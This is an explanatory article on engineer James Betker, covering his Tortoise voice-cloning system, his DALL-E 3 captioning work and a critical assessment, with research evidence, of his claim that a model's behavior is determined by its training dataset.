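# James Betker on datasets and the arrival of general intelligence

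## Who James Betker is and what he has built

James Betker is a machine-learning engineer who built a speech synthesizer called Tortoise on computers in his basement and then joined OpenAI. He is known mainly for writing in June 2023 that a model's behavior comes entirely from its training data, and for forecasting in June 2024 that general intelligence would arrive in three to five years.

Both claims appeared on his personal blog, Non_Interactive, named for his liking for programs that do their work out of sight. In *What is Non-Interactive?* he tells visitors to expect "few citations, few empirical results and little mathematical rigor", which is how he likes to write in his spare time. That fairly describes the later, more philosophical posts. The earlier ones are closer to a lab notebook, with settings, failures and working code, and they show where his later opinions came from.

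### Home experiments

Betker went to university in 2000 hoping to learn how the mind works and moved to computer science two years later, as he recalls in one of the oldest posts on his blog, Non_Int. He later spent five years at Google, during which machine learning was a hobby. He considered himself to have joined the field professionally only when he left Google in 2022.

The hobby turned to images because Betker owned VHS-quality recordings of a cooking show, *Good Eats*, and wanted to sharpen them. This requires a generative model, a neural network that produces new images, text or sound resembling the examples it was trained on, which together are called its dataset. Betker wrote his own training software and began changing one thing at a time, including hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training starts. One of these is the batch size, the number of examples a network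 processes before each adjustment. Larger batches sped up training and also permanently improved every image-sharpening model he had trained.

He also tried to invent an architecture, which is the design of a network's computations and how they connect. His "switched convolutions" let a network select among several image filters at each point of a picture. They cut the error of one image compressor by 20 percent, but they made results slightly worse in an image classifier and a well-known face generator, and made no difference in a network that divides pictures into regions. Betker decided that the idea was not worth pursuing further in that form.

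His next proposal, *Triforce*, contained no new architecture, as he readily admitted. It was OpenAI's first image generator, DALL-E, with a better final stage, and he offered it as a general method for any medium a computer can store. He wrote that he would apply it to speech and that the result would be slow and enormous. By then he had spent months collecting recordings.

### How Tortoise works

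That speech system became Tortoise, which reads text aloud in any person's voice, given a few short recordings of that person. Betker described its second version in *TorToiSe Architectural Design Doc* (April 2022) and in the paper *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (2023).

Audio is difficult for a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, because the sequences are so long. A second of audio at the quality Betker used is about 22,000 numbers, and a transformer compares every element of a sequence with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the length. Betker therefore split the work among several networks and trained them separately. As he explained in *The case for composite models* (2022), the other networks are there so that the main one doesn't have to do a computation that no available hardware could have carried out.

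1. **Speech becomes tokens.** The system first converts audio to a MEL spectrogram, a chart of how strong each band of pitch is from moment to moment, which is 256 times shorter than the raw signal. A small network called a VQVAE shortens it another four times and replaces each slice with the nearest entry in a list of 8,192 sound codes. A second of speech is now some 21 or 22 whole numbers, or tokens, and a spoken sentence is only about twice as long as its written form.

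2. **A model predicts the tokens.** The main network is an autoregressive model: it produces its output one piece at a time and predicts each piece from the pieces before it. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the speech tokens, the model multiplies a chain of predictions:

   P(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ | text, voice) = ∏ P(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁, text, voice)

The "voice" term is a single list of numbers that another small network computes from the user's recordings, so copying a new speaker requires no further training.

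3. **Another model ranks the candidates.** Always taking the likeliest next token tends to yield a drawn-out "uhhh" or silence. Tortoise instead samples many versions of the sentence, and a network called CLVP, which has learned to tell matching pairs of text and speech from mismatched ones, scores them. Only the best go forward. The April 2022 version had a second ranker that compared each candidate with the target voice, but Betker thought it contributed little.

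4. **A diffusion model restores the sound.** The tokens have lost so much detail that speech decoded straight from them is nearly unintelligible. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps (64 in the paper), rebuilds a full spectrogram under the guidance of the chosen candidate and the voice recordings. An off-the-shelf program then turns the spectrogram into audio.

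Late in training, Betker switched the diffusion model's input from the bare tokens to the autoregressive model's richer internal signals. This improved the sound more than any other design choice for the diffusion model. The whole procedure is slow, hence the name. A medium-sized sentence took two minutes on an old Nvidia K80 processor.

Very little of this was specific to sound. The autoregressive model is a standard GPT-2, the design OpenAI had published for text. It has 420 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the largest GPT-2 and 12 billion in DALL-E. Betker spent most of his effort on the data. He started with two public collections containing 896 hours of transcribed speech and added 49,000 hours scraped from audiobooks and podcasts, stopping when his disks were full. His software cut the recordings at half-second silences and kept clips of 5 to 20 seconds. Classifiers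 he had trained then discarded clips with music, background noise, echo, telephone sound or several people talking. The scraped audio had no transcripts, so he generated them with a speech-recognition model that he had first trained to punctuate. The DALL-E 3 paper, which he later co-wrote at OpenAI, describes a similar method for pictures.

Tortoise's abilities reflected its data distribution, meaning how often each kind of example, and each combination of features, occurred in its training data. Most of that data was audiobooks, so Tortoise was good at reading books and poetry and poor at other kinds of speech. Betker warned in the project's README, *TorToiSe*, that it would do badly with strong accents and the voices of minorities because he had made no effort to balance the recordings. He also told users to avoid reference clips with music or noise, since he had removed such clips from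 the training data. He was therefore explaining a model's abilities and limits by its training data more than a year before his 2023 post.

Training ran in two stages, first on the large scraped collection and then on the small clean ones. The long first stage is like the pretraining of language models, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. Tortoise has no equivalent of the reinforcement learning (RL) that now usually follows, in which a model tries actions and training adjusts it toward those that earn a higher reward. It uses CLVP's scores to choose among finished candidates, not to change the model that produced them. In a later post, *The Paradigm*, Betker wrote that successes from the Go program AlphaGo to ChatGPT all combined broad learning from data with RL.

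Betker trained Tortoise for about a year on eight RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model sold to gamers. In *My deep learning rig* (2022), he described two nearly identical servers in his utility room, inside an enclosure of cinderblocks and sheet metal, on electrical circuits he had installed for them. He rented out one server to strangers over the internet, and the income paid for electricity and repairs. He estimated that the computer that trained Tortoise cost about $15,000.

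That figure leaves out the cost of finding good hyperparameters. Betker took those for three of his networks from OpenAI's publications, and wrote that without them the project "would have been a non-starter", because the search takes far more computing than he could afford. Tortoise may therefore not prove that data is all that matters, since good settings may look unimportant to someone who starts with ones that another laboratory has already paid to find.

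Betker claims in his paper that Tortoise surpassed all earlier text-to-speech systems in realism. His evidence is thin. He provides sample recordings and a home-made metric, but no listening test or table of scores against rivals. The metric is doubtful because it relies on CLVP, the same kind of network that picks Tortoise's outputs. Other developers took up the system. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded some 14,500 stars for it on the code-sharing site GitHub and about 2,000 copies made for further work. Speech researchers still cite it, most recently in *MagpieTTS-LF* (2026), a paper on generating long recordings.

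### Releasing a voice-cloning tool

Tortoise worked better than Betker had planned, and after hearing the last few versions he began to wonder whether the project was unethical. He wrote in the README that it was easy to think of ways to misuse a program that copies voices, but he gave several reasons for releasing it anyway. He said that it was good at little besides reading aloud, that its dataset contained no public figures, and that its imitations of them would not fool most people. He was also releasing a detector for audio generated by Tortoise. Finally, he argued that if a tinkerer with a bachelor's degree and a $15,000 computer could build such a program, any motivated company or state could too, and he preferred that the public know what was possible.

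He conceded in the same list that a larger model and dataset would probably remove the first two limits, so he withheld the details of how he had trained the system until he saw how the community responded. This hindered people who wanted to improve Tortoise more than people who wanted to abuse it. *Why can't TorToiSe be fine-tuned?*, a post by an outside developer, attributes the difficulty to the VQVAE, which is needed for further training and can't be rebuilt without Betker's dataset. Cloning a voice required no further training, only three ten-second clips, and the README recommended YouTube interviews as a source. About a year later, his 2023 paper published the hyperparameters and much of the method.

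The detector is a classifier that estimates the probability that a clip came from Tortoise. Betker reported perfect accuracy on the sample files in the project's own folders, which is a weak test, and he told users to treat the result as no more than a strong signal. The detector also can't identify clips generated by other programs.

His argument that others could build the same thing has held up well, but his reassurance about public figures was true of Tortoise at most. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. That June someone imitating the voice and writing style of Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Such a fraud succeeds or fails before anyone thinks of running a detector, so some developers have looked for a safeguard that acts earlier.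 In *Voice Cloning with Consent*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models including Tortoise, proposes a "voice consent gate" that allows the system to clone a voice only after the speaker has explicitly agreed. Such a gate can work in a hosted service, but users could delete it from a program like Tortoise, which they download and run at home.

### Work at OpenAI

Betker had appealed in Tortoise's README to any ethical organization with the computing power to train a much larger version. By October 2022 he was a research engineer at OpenAI, with access to a couple of hundred processors. He announced the move in *I've Joined OpenAI* (2022), which largely defends the company against the complaint that it was no longer open. He pointed out that Tortoise had drawn on OpenAI's published designs and code as well as its hyperparameters. He accepted that safety was the real motive for many of the company's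 decisions to keep models closed. "AI systems are dangerous and becoming more dangerous," he wrote, though he thought the alarm over GPT-2 laughable in retrospect. Secrecy frightened him more, and he asked readers to imagine that Cellebrite, a company that sells phone-extraction tools to police forces, had developed Tortoise and told nobody.

His first large project there was the image generator DALL-E 3. When it came out in September 2023, Betker called it a labor of love that had taken him and two colleagues, Aditya and Gabe, a little over a year. By then he had returned to speech. In *GPT-4o* (2024) he recounts joining that project with Alexis Conneau in mid-2023 to scale up speech models, a goal close to the request in the README. OpenAI credits him with helping to write the launch announcement for GPT-4o, a model that converses by voice, and to produce the demonstrations.

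None of his blog posts is devoted to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. *The new ChatGPT Images is here*, OpenAI's December 2025 announcement of an image model, lists him as one of 21 "research collaborators" outside the core team. His August 2026 blog post mentions no employer.

### Warnings about the web and about speed

Betker had helped to create the danger of voice cloning. In *GPT might be an information virus*, written in March 2023, some months into his job at OpenAI, he described a danger to the economics of publishing that he thought nobody could prevent. Businesses already paid content farms to write web pages that would rank well in search engines, and ChatGPT did the same work better, faster and at less cost. Betker expected it to do as much damage within a year as the farms had done in a decade. As machine text crowded out human text, he thought, people would stop writing because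 no one would notice their work, and stop reading because they could ask an assistant instead. He expected Google to suffer most because it had no way to filter out the machine text. Text, images and audio would be affected first, while video was "probably safe for a few years".

The weak point in Betker's argument is his claim that generated content is undetectable "and therefore unstoppable". He offered no evidence that it is undetectable, and a search engine can rank a page low without identifying its author, by using the site's reputation or who links to it. His timing for video was about right. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a model that produced realistic video with matching speech and sound effects. When a Hacker News thread took up the post again, one commenter applied its disease metaphor to what they saw as a different harm, that everyone's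 prose and thinking had shrunk to a single narrow style.

The post is gloomy but ends cheerfully. Betker thought that the old web was dying anyway and that anyone would soon be able to carry a compressed version of human knowledge on a USB stick. He added in a footnote that he was glad a company committed to "doing it right" was leading the change.

That confidence is absent from *We Should Slow Down* (August 2026). A few weeks earlier, employees of the leading AI companies, 1,268 of them by the count in *The Wisdom of Slowmaxxing*, had asked the US government to pace the development of AI deliberately. Betker had missed the petition while on vacation and now said he was "categorically in favor". He feared that packing an age of progress into a few years would strain already fragile institutions. He wrote that the two companies he held responsible, but did not name, had debts to pay and valuations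 to justify. In his view, they would rush ahead if AI proved as transformative as they believed, a recession would follow if it did not, and only government could slow them down.

In the same post he said he was proud of the companies that release their models for anyone to download, and he called a future with two corporate gatekeepers dark. He did not discuss how a government could control the pace of a technology that anyone can run at home.

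## The claim that the dataset determines the model

Betker published the five-paragraph post *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* on June 10, 2023, while he was building DALL-E 3. He wrote that in almost a year at OpenAI he had trained more generative models than "anyone really has any right to train", and that the runs kept resembling one another whatever he changed. He drew three conclusions from this, which are easier to judge separately.

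Betker first claims that pretty much every model of the same dataset "converges to the same point", given enough weights (the numbers a network learns) and enough training time. His examples come from image generation. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, produced the same images as transformers, and autoregressive models produced the same images as diffusion models (Tortoise uses both kinds).

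Betker's second conclusion is that a model's behavior depends on its dataset and "nothing else". He rules out architecture, hyperparameters and the choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). In his view, these only help apply computing power to the data efficiently. His third conclusion is that when people use the names "ChatGPT", "Bard" or "Claude", they are referring to a dataset and not to a set of weights.

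If all large, fully trained models of a dataset behave alike, then the dataset determines their behavior, and knowing a model's design doesn't help predict what it does. This doesn't follow for a model that is too small or whose training stopped too early, because its design affects how close it gets to that shared behavior. Betker leaves out these two conditions when he writes "nothing else", though he had stated them a paragraph earlier.

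Even if the dataset determines the model, it doesn't follow that the model is the dataset, at least if Betker meant that literally. If OpenAI deleted ChatGPT's weights and kept the training data, nobody could chat with the data until someone trained a new network on it. Betker probably meant something looser, that ChatGPT differs from Claude because the two companies used different data. That claim does follow if the dataset determines the model, and it is more interesting.

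Betker's evidence is his own experience. The post contains no images, measurements or model sizes. He doesn't say whether "the same images" means that two generators produce matching pictures for each prompt or only the same mix of subjects and styles over thousands of prompts. He also doesn't say how many weights or how much training is "enough", so if two models differed, a defender of the claim could always reply that one of them hadn't had enough.

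### Why convergence is plausible

Betker gives no derivation, but there is a standard argument in his favor. In pretraining, a network learns to reduce its cross-entropy, a penalty for giving a low probability to things that actually occur. If *p* is the data distribution and *q* is the model's, the penalty splits into two parts:

H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(x) ln *q*(x) = H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ *q*)

H(*p*) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model can remove. D(*p* ‖ *q*) is the divergence between data and model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible model is therefore *p*. The formula has no term for architecture, so any network flexible enough to represent *p* has the same best solution.

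Suppose 70 percent of the pictures in a dataset are of dogs and 30 percent are of cats. A model that assigns them probabilities of 70 and 30 percent has a loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.611 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). A model that assigns 60 and 40 percent has a loss of −0.7 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.4, or about 0.632 nats. The difference of about 0.02 nats is the divergence, and training pushes a network of any design to remove it. To do so, the network has to learn how common dogs are as well as what they look like. Betker had also noticed this in his models, which picked up "what photos humans are likely to take".

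The same reasoning applies to diffusion models, which instead minimize the squared error in their estimate of the noise. At each step, the best estimate comes from averaging all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability, and this average also depends only on the data.

But real models don't reach the minimum loss. In the example, the second model's loss is only 3.5 percent higher, yet it draws a third more cats. Under Pinsker's inequality, a model with an excess loss of ε nats can misjudge the probability of any event by at most √(ε/2), which here is about ten percentage points. That limits the error on a single choice between dogs and cats, but an image or an essay involves thousands of choices, and the excess adds up. A thousand choices at 0.02 nats each make 20 nats, and at that level the inequality no longer limits the error.

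Betker described a similar problem in *The State of ML in 2023*, which he wrote that October. He observed that image generators still couldn't tell left from right, although a single bit can express the distinction. One bit is a tiny part of the loss on a whole picture, so training does little to correct the error, but it matters a great deal to a user who asked for the dog on the left. He thought that larger models would capture such details because they fit the data more closely and compress it more. He called it "kind of hopeless" to seek truly intelligent behavior in relatively small models like Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion. His condition of "enough weights" may therefore exclude many of the models that people were using when he wrote the post.

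The argument also has a gap that no amount of scale closes. Engineers minimize the loss on a finite collection of examples, and a model that did this perfectly would reproduce the collection. When a model draws something new, it fills in between its examples, and the formula doesn't guarantee that two architectures will fill in the same way. If Betker's generators did make the same new images, he had observed something that the mathematics alone doesn't predict. The formula also covers only pretraining, since in RL, as he later wrote in *The Paradigm*, a model learns a policy rather than a data distribution.

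### What is left for architecture

Two weeks after the post, Betker published *Ablations are really important* (2023), which seems to contradict it. "Implementation matters a lot", he wrote. Transformers that two people write from scratch will often perform differently because of small decisions about the optimizer, the scale of the starting weights or the placement of the layers that keep the numbers in range. He still called data and compute the two most important determinants of performance. The posts are compatible if the small decisions affect how much a network learns from a given amount of computing, while the data determine what there is to learn.

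An ablation, in this sense, means changing one part of a system, retraining it and comparing the results. Betker advised researchers to count the matrix multiplications in both versions, because networks make use of any extra computation. He suspected that many apparent improvements in architecture come from extra computation or more careful implementation.

He had already described what the parts of a network do in *The Fundamental Building Blocks of DL* (2022). The plain layers store information, so a network that models very diverse data needs more or wider ones. Attention mixes information between words or pixels. Other components keep training stable, and simple nonlinear functions let the network represent complicated distributions. Betker thought the best and worst choices of nonlinear function usually come within 5 percent of each other, as long as an engineer follows a few rules.

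By March 2024, in *Learned Structures*, he had concluded that only two kinds of architectural change make a real difference across model sizes. Some improve numerical stability, which he called "a bit of a black art". The others make a network more expressive in ways that it can learn to use, and he arranged these as a series:

- In an ordinary layer, the elements of one list of numbers interact through fixed weights.
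- Attention lets a whole set of such lists interact with one another.
- A mixture of experts also lets the network choose which weights to apply to each input, much as Betker's switched convolutions had chosen among image filters.

Betker suggested that this helps because it makes a network learn in stages. Training adjusts every weight from the start, so billions of them compete to learn the same simple patterns, such as that "park" and "frisbee" often appear near "dog". Attention is of little use to a network that can't yet tell "black" from "white", and a mixture of experts at first chooses its weights more or less at random. Both become useful later, when the network has learned the simple patterns and needs more capacity for the difficult ones. Betker admitted that he had no empirical proof of this.

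He also gave an example of a model that can't fit its data. StyleGAN, a fast image generator, makes excellent pictures when all its training images are of one kind, such as centered faces. The quality drops when it is trained on a broad collection of images from the web, and he says this is because the distribution is too wide for the model's parameters. He proposed training several StyleGANs, each on one kind of object, together with a "composer" that would learn where to put the objects in the picture.

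Betker suspected that engineers could get "another meaningful increase in performance" by adding more structures like those in his series. This is hard to reconcile with "nothing else", but it fits the conditional version of the claim, because nobody trains a model to the theoretical minimum, and for a fixed budget the architecture helps determine how close the model comes.

### Children and the reversal curse

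People often argue that today's architectures lack something important because children learn from much less data. Betker called this argument a pet peeve in *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) and checked it with a rough calculation. Meta's Llama 65B was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 22.4 trillion bits at 16 bits per token. A three-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 47.3 million seconds in total. The child has received more raw data than Llama if they took in more than 474,000 bits per waking second.

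Betker estimated that the eyes can take in 26 billion bits a second, the skin 4 million and the ears 160,000. Vision or touch alone would be enough, though hearing would not. He conceded that the brain uses only a small part of what the eyes receive, and he answered the objection that experience is repetitive by saying that the internet is too.

The calculation shows that we can't simply assume a child's dataset is small. It is much weaker evidence that children and models learn equally efficiently, because it counts what the senses could register, not what a child could learn from it. Two successive seconds of looking at a nursery wall count as billions of bits but contain almost no new information. Children born blind also lack by far the largest of these sensory streams and still learn to talk and reason, although by Betker's count touch would keep them above the threshold. He readily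 granted that brains use far less energy than computers.

In *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023), Betker gave a similar explanation for a newly reported failure of language models. *The Reversal Curse*, the paper that named the failure, found that GPT-4 could answer questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 percent of the time, but reversed questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", only 33 percent of the time. Betker argued that this was a failure of recall and that the dataset explained it, though many readers would take it as a failure of elementary logic.

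On Betker's account, a model has limited capacity for the facts it uses to predict its next word, and it learns from the data which ones are useful to retrieve. The words "Tom Cruise" appear constantly on the web, so a model benefits from connecting them to many facts about the actor. His mother's name is rare, so a model has little reason to use capacity on it. When a model reasons, by contrast, it works within the text it is currently reading. After Betker told GPT-3.5 who Tom Cruise's mother was, it easily named her son. He added that he often can't name a familiar face himself, though he can picture the face when he hears the name.

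*The Reversal Curse* supports him on one point, since its experiments also found that models can reverse a fact given in the prompt. But the rarity of a name can't be the whole explanation, because the failure also occurred with invented facts in which neither name was famous. For example, models trained on the statement that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* couldn't name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The failure persisted across model sizes and families, and adding varied versions of the training data didn't fix it.

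Later work has looked for causes beyond the dataset. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that the curse weakens when models are trained to predict words from the text on both sides, not just the text before them. That changes the training objective, which Betker doesn't list among his irrelevant factors but which his "nothing else" would cover. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2026) conjectures that transformers have trouble keeping their representation of a concept consistent and separate from others. If so, the architecture is part of the cause. Neither paper undermines Betker's distinction between recalling and reasoning, but his case that the data alone explain poor recall looks weaker than it did in 2023.

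### DALL-E 3: changing the captions

*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the DALL-E 3 paper by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes Betker's best-documented attempt to change a model by changing its data. Image generators of the time often ignored parts of a prompt. The team blamed the captions in the training data, which mostly came from text attached to images on the web. Such text seldom mentions details like the sink in a kitchen or the number and position of objects, and some of it is unrelated to the picture. One photograph of a bathtub came with an advertisement for a plumbing website.

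The remedy was to have a model write new descriptions, known as synthetic captions. The team built an autoregressive captioner, much like a language model, that also receives a compressed summary of the image from CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with text. If *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the tokens and F(*i*) is CLIP's summary of image *i*, training maximizes

Σ ln P(*t*ⱼ | preceding tokens, F(*i*))

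The first captioner had learned from ordinary captions, which tend to leave out details, and its own captions tended to do the same. The team trained one copy of it further on a small set of captions that described only the main subject, and another copy on long descriptions that covered background, colors, style and any visible text. For the bathtub, one copy wrote a plain sentence and the other wrote a paragraph that included the pendant lights and the potted plant. The team ran both copies on every image in the dataset.

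They trained three identical diffusion models on the same images, with about a billion training examples each. One model saw only the original captions. For the other two, 95 percent of the captions were synthetic, short for one model and long for the other. Each model then generated 50,000 images, and they used CLIP to score how well the images matched their captions. Both models trained on synthetic captions did slightly better than the first model when tested on human captions, and markedly better when tested on long synthetic ones. The larger gain is less impressive because the synthetic test captions came from the same captioner as the training captions, so the test on human captions is fairer.

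The team also had to decide how many human captions to keep. A generator trained only on machine-written text will adapt to patterns in that text, such as always starting with "a" or ending with a period, and may then do badly with prompts that lack them. They tried mixtures with 65, 80, 90 and 95 percent long synthetic captions. They dropped the 65 percent version halfway through because it was far behind on every test. Among the others, a higher share of synthetic captions always gave a better score, and DALL-E 3 used 95 percent.

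Betker and colleagues had changed the data to improve the model, but it was now trained on long descriptions, and most people type short prompts. They therefore had GPT-4 expand each prompt into a detailed description, like those in the training data, before the image generator received it.

They compared the finished system with its predecessor and with Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open model. In the table, the CLIP score measures how well images match ordinary captions. DrawBench is a set of difficult prompts, and a version of GPT-4 that accepts images judged whether each picture was correct. The last three rows, from the T2I-CompBench benchmark, measure whether the right object has the right property.

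| Test | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 32.0 | 31.4 | 30.5 |
| DrawBench, original prompts | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| DrawBench, expanded prompts | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Colors | 81.1% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Shapes | 67.5% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Textures | 80.7% | 63.7% | 55.2% |

Expanding the prompts raised DALL-E 3's DrawBench score by more than ten points and the other models' scores by only three or four, as expected if it had learned from long captions and they had not. The GPT-4 judge was no better than chance on some tasks, including counting, so the team also asked people to choose between pairs of images and reported the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. For following prompts, DALL-E 3 scored 153 and its nearest rival, Midjourney 5.2, scored −105. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means DALL-E 3 would be preferred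 in about four comparisons out of five. DALL-E 3 also led Midjourney by 74 to 31 for style and by 71 to 49 for coherence, which is whether objects and bodies look possible. Its lead was by far the largest in prompt following, the ability that better captions should improve, but the raters judged this against expanded prompts, the kind DALL-E 3 had learned from.

Some of the failures also appear to come from the captions. DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases like "to the left of", and the team traced this to the captioner, which was unreliable about where things were. The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 drew particular species badly. Its spelling mistakes may have a different cause. The team suspected the component that reads the prompt, which receives whole words as single tokens and so gives the generator no direct information about the letters. They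 proposed trying a model that reads individual characters, which would change the design rather than the data.

The captions also can't be credited with the whole improvement over DALL-E 2. DALL-E 3 was a larger version of the models in the caption experiments. It also had a new final stage that sharpened faces and lettering, along with many other improvements that the paper doesn't describe. Betker and colleagues lacked the time and computing to test these separately, and they warned readers not to attribute the benchmark results to synthetic captions alone. Only the smaller experiments isolate the effect of the captions, because the team changed the data while holding the architecture fixed. A test of convergence would have to keep the captions the same and change the network, and the paper contains no such comparison.

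## Evidence and objections to the dataset claim

Betker's post reached its widest audience in April 2024, about ten months after he wrote it, when the programmer Simon Willison quoted most of it on his blog and readers of the forum Hacker News argued over it at length. The most common complaint was that architecture obviously matters, because a plain network without attention can't relate one word to another and would perform worse than a transformer no matter how much text it was trained on.

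Betker joined the thread, agreed, and narrowed his claim. He had meant two large networks with the same basic components, and by "behavior" he had meant their typical responses. He also offered a bet. Suppose someone trains a transformer and a Mamba (a newer design without attention) on the same public collection of text, trains a second transformer on Reddit comments, and stops each at the same exam score. Betker would bet a lot of money that the first transformer would answer much like the Mamba and quite unlike the second transformer. One reader found this circular, since stopping models at equal scores makes them equally good by construction. But equally good models can still answer differently, so the bet isn't circular. It is about what a model tends to say, not how quickly or cheaply it becomes good, which is where architecture matters most.

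In 2025 the machine-learning researcher Jack Morris applied a similar idea to the history of the field. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, he counts four breakthroughs and ties each to a source of data that nobody had used at scale before:

- Deep image classifiers opened up ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures.
- Transformers opened up the text of the web.
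- Training on human feedback opened up people's judgments of which answers are good.
- Reasoning models opened up "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer.

Morris argues that the underlying methods dated from the 1990s or earlier, and that some other architecture would have come along if nobody had invented the transformer. His best example is a group that spent about a year adjusting a rival design until it performed about as well as a transformer on the same data. He infers that a dataset limits what any model can learn from it. But a year of adjustments is a lot of architecture research, and in his own list a new method made each data source usable. His thesis is also about what drives progress, so it could be true even if two designs trained on the same data behaved quite differently.

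### Whether separately trained models converge

Diffusion models allow a strict test of convergence, because an experimenter can start two of them from the same random noise and compare the pictures. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran this test on models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Some were U-Nets, a kind of convolutional network, and others were transformers. The team used 10,000 noise samples and measured the similarity of the models' pictures with a network designed to detect copied images, on which a score of 0.4 indicates a strong resemblance. Among seven models, even the least similar pair scored above 0.6 about 70 percent of the time.

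That is good evidence for what Betker said about convolutional networks and transformers. It is stronger than his claim needs, because two models could produce dogs and cats in the same proportions and still turn the same noise into different animals. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the family that includes StyleGAN, failed the test. Zhang and colleagues thought this meant that GANs hadn't captured the data distribution. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, give a reason that doesn't imply such a failure. A GAN's noise can be rotated arbitrarily without changing the range of pictures it produces, so each training run may learn a different mapping. The test also doesn't cover autoregressive models, which don't start from a noisy picture, so the only support for Betker's remark that they produce the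 same images as diffusion models is still his word.

Agreement also fell when Zhang and colleagues had the models fill in missing parts of pictures. U-Nets still matched U-Nets and transformers matched transformers, but the two kinds matched each other much less. The team suspected that the incomplete pictures were unlike anything in the training data. If so, different designs agree only on inputs similar to their training data.

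In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of U-Nets with the same architecture on sets of celebrity faces that had no pictures in common. With 100 faces or fewer, each network reproduced its own training pictures. With 1,000, the generated faces were distorted versions of training examples. With 100,000 each, the two networks drew nearly the same face from the same noise, and it resembled nothing in either set. The result therefore depends on the data distribution rather than the particular files, and the distribution is probably what Betker meant by "dataset". *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports the same effect in larger networks, versions of Stable Diffusion trained on a huge collection of captioned web images.

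Follow-up work has made the agreement look less remarkable. Wang and colleagues trained U-Nets and transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 small face pictures and again got similar images from the same noise. They then predicted those images without a neural network, using only the average face μ and the covariance Σ, which records how pixels vary together:

x = μ + Σ^½ (Σ + σ²I)^−½ (z − μ)

Here *z* is the starting noise, σ is its strength and I is the identity matrix. This formula accounts for much of the resemblance. When the team sorted the faces so that the two sets had different averages or variances, the networks' outputs were markedly less similar, which is direct evidence that the data influence the result. The finding also means that two networks can produce similar outputs because both have learned the coarse statistics that almost any design would learn.

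The agreement is weaker in fine detail. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, had two networks, trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces, remove noise from the same pictures. The networks' corrections were closely aligned when the noise was heavy, but at the lowest noise level their similarity was only 0.55, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

Many generators add fresh random noise at every step, and Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) found in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* that this noise matters far more than the starting noise. Using the networks that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had trained, they measured an average similarity of 0.91 between images made with the same injected noise and 0.02 between images made with different injected noise. Two networks trained on only 500 butterfly pictures each also produced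 similar butterflies when given the same injected noise. Matching pictures are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed that both networks have learned the whole distribution.

### Where new images come from

Since a perfect fit to a finite dataset would only copy it, Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, argue that originality comes from the network's design. If the training images are *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and *x* is a noisy picture, the weighted average that an ideal diffusion model computes becomes (leaving out a rescaling that many models use):

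D(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *y*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(−‖*x* − *y*ᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The training image nearest to *x* gets the most weight, so the next step moves *x* toward it, which increases that image's weight further. As the noise σ shrinks, one image ends up with all the weight and the model outputs a copy of it. So any model that produces a new image has not fully minimized its training loss.

Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two properties of convolutional networks. Each pixel's correction depends only on a neighborhood around it (locality), and the network treats every position in the picture alike (equivariance). Under these limits, the network matches each neighborhood to a training patch separately, and that patch can come from anywhere in any training image. The result is one of exponentially many possible mosaics of training patches. After calibrating the size of the neighborhood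 at each step, they could calculate what a trained network would draw from a given noise sample. On four standard datasets, their predictions explained a median of 94 to 96 percent of the variation in the best-matched network's pixels. The theory also accounts for generated people with too many limbs, because late in the process the neighborhoods are too small for one part of the picture to affect another. For networks with attention, the predictions are less accurate, explaining about 77 percent of the variation.

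The best reply on Betker's behalf is that the data produce the locality. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, show that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, also relies on nearby pixels, because nearby pixels in photographs are correlated. On specialized datasets, the pattern of reliance is drastically different. They conclude that architecture's main role is to capture patterns already in the data.

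Levine and Weiss (2026) show in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that this can't be the whole explanation. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces, started them from the same noise, and varied only small details of the design. The standard network, which shrinks the picture three times before enlarging it, generated plausible new faces. With four shrinking stages it mostly copied its training pictures, and with two it generated badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, which hold the features a network computes, made the faces blurry. Because the data were identical, their statistics can't explain these differences.

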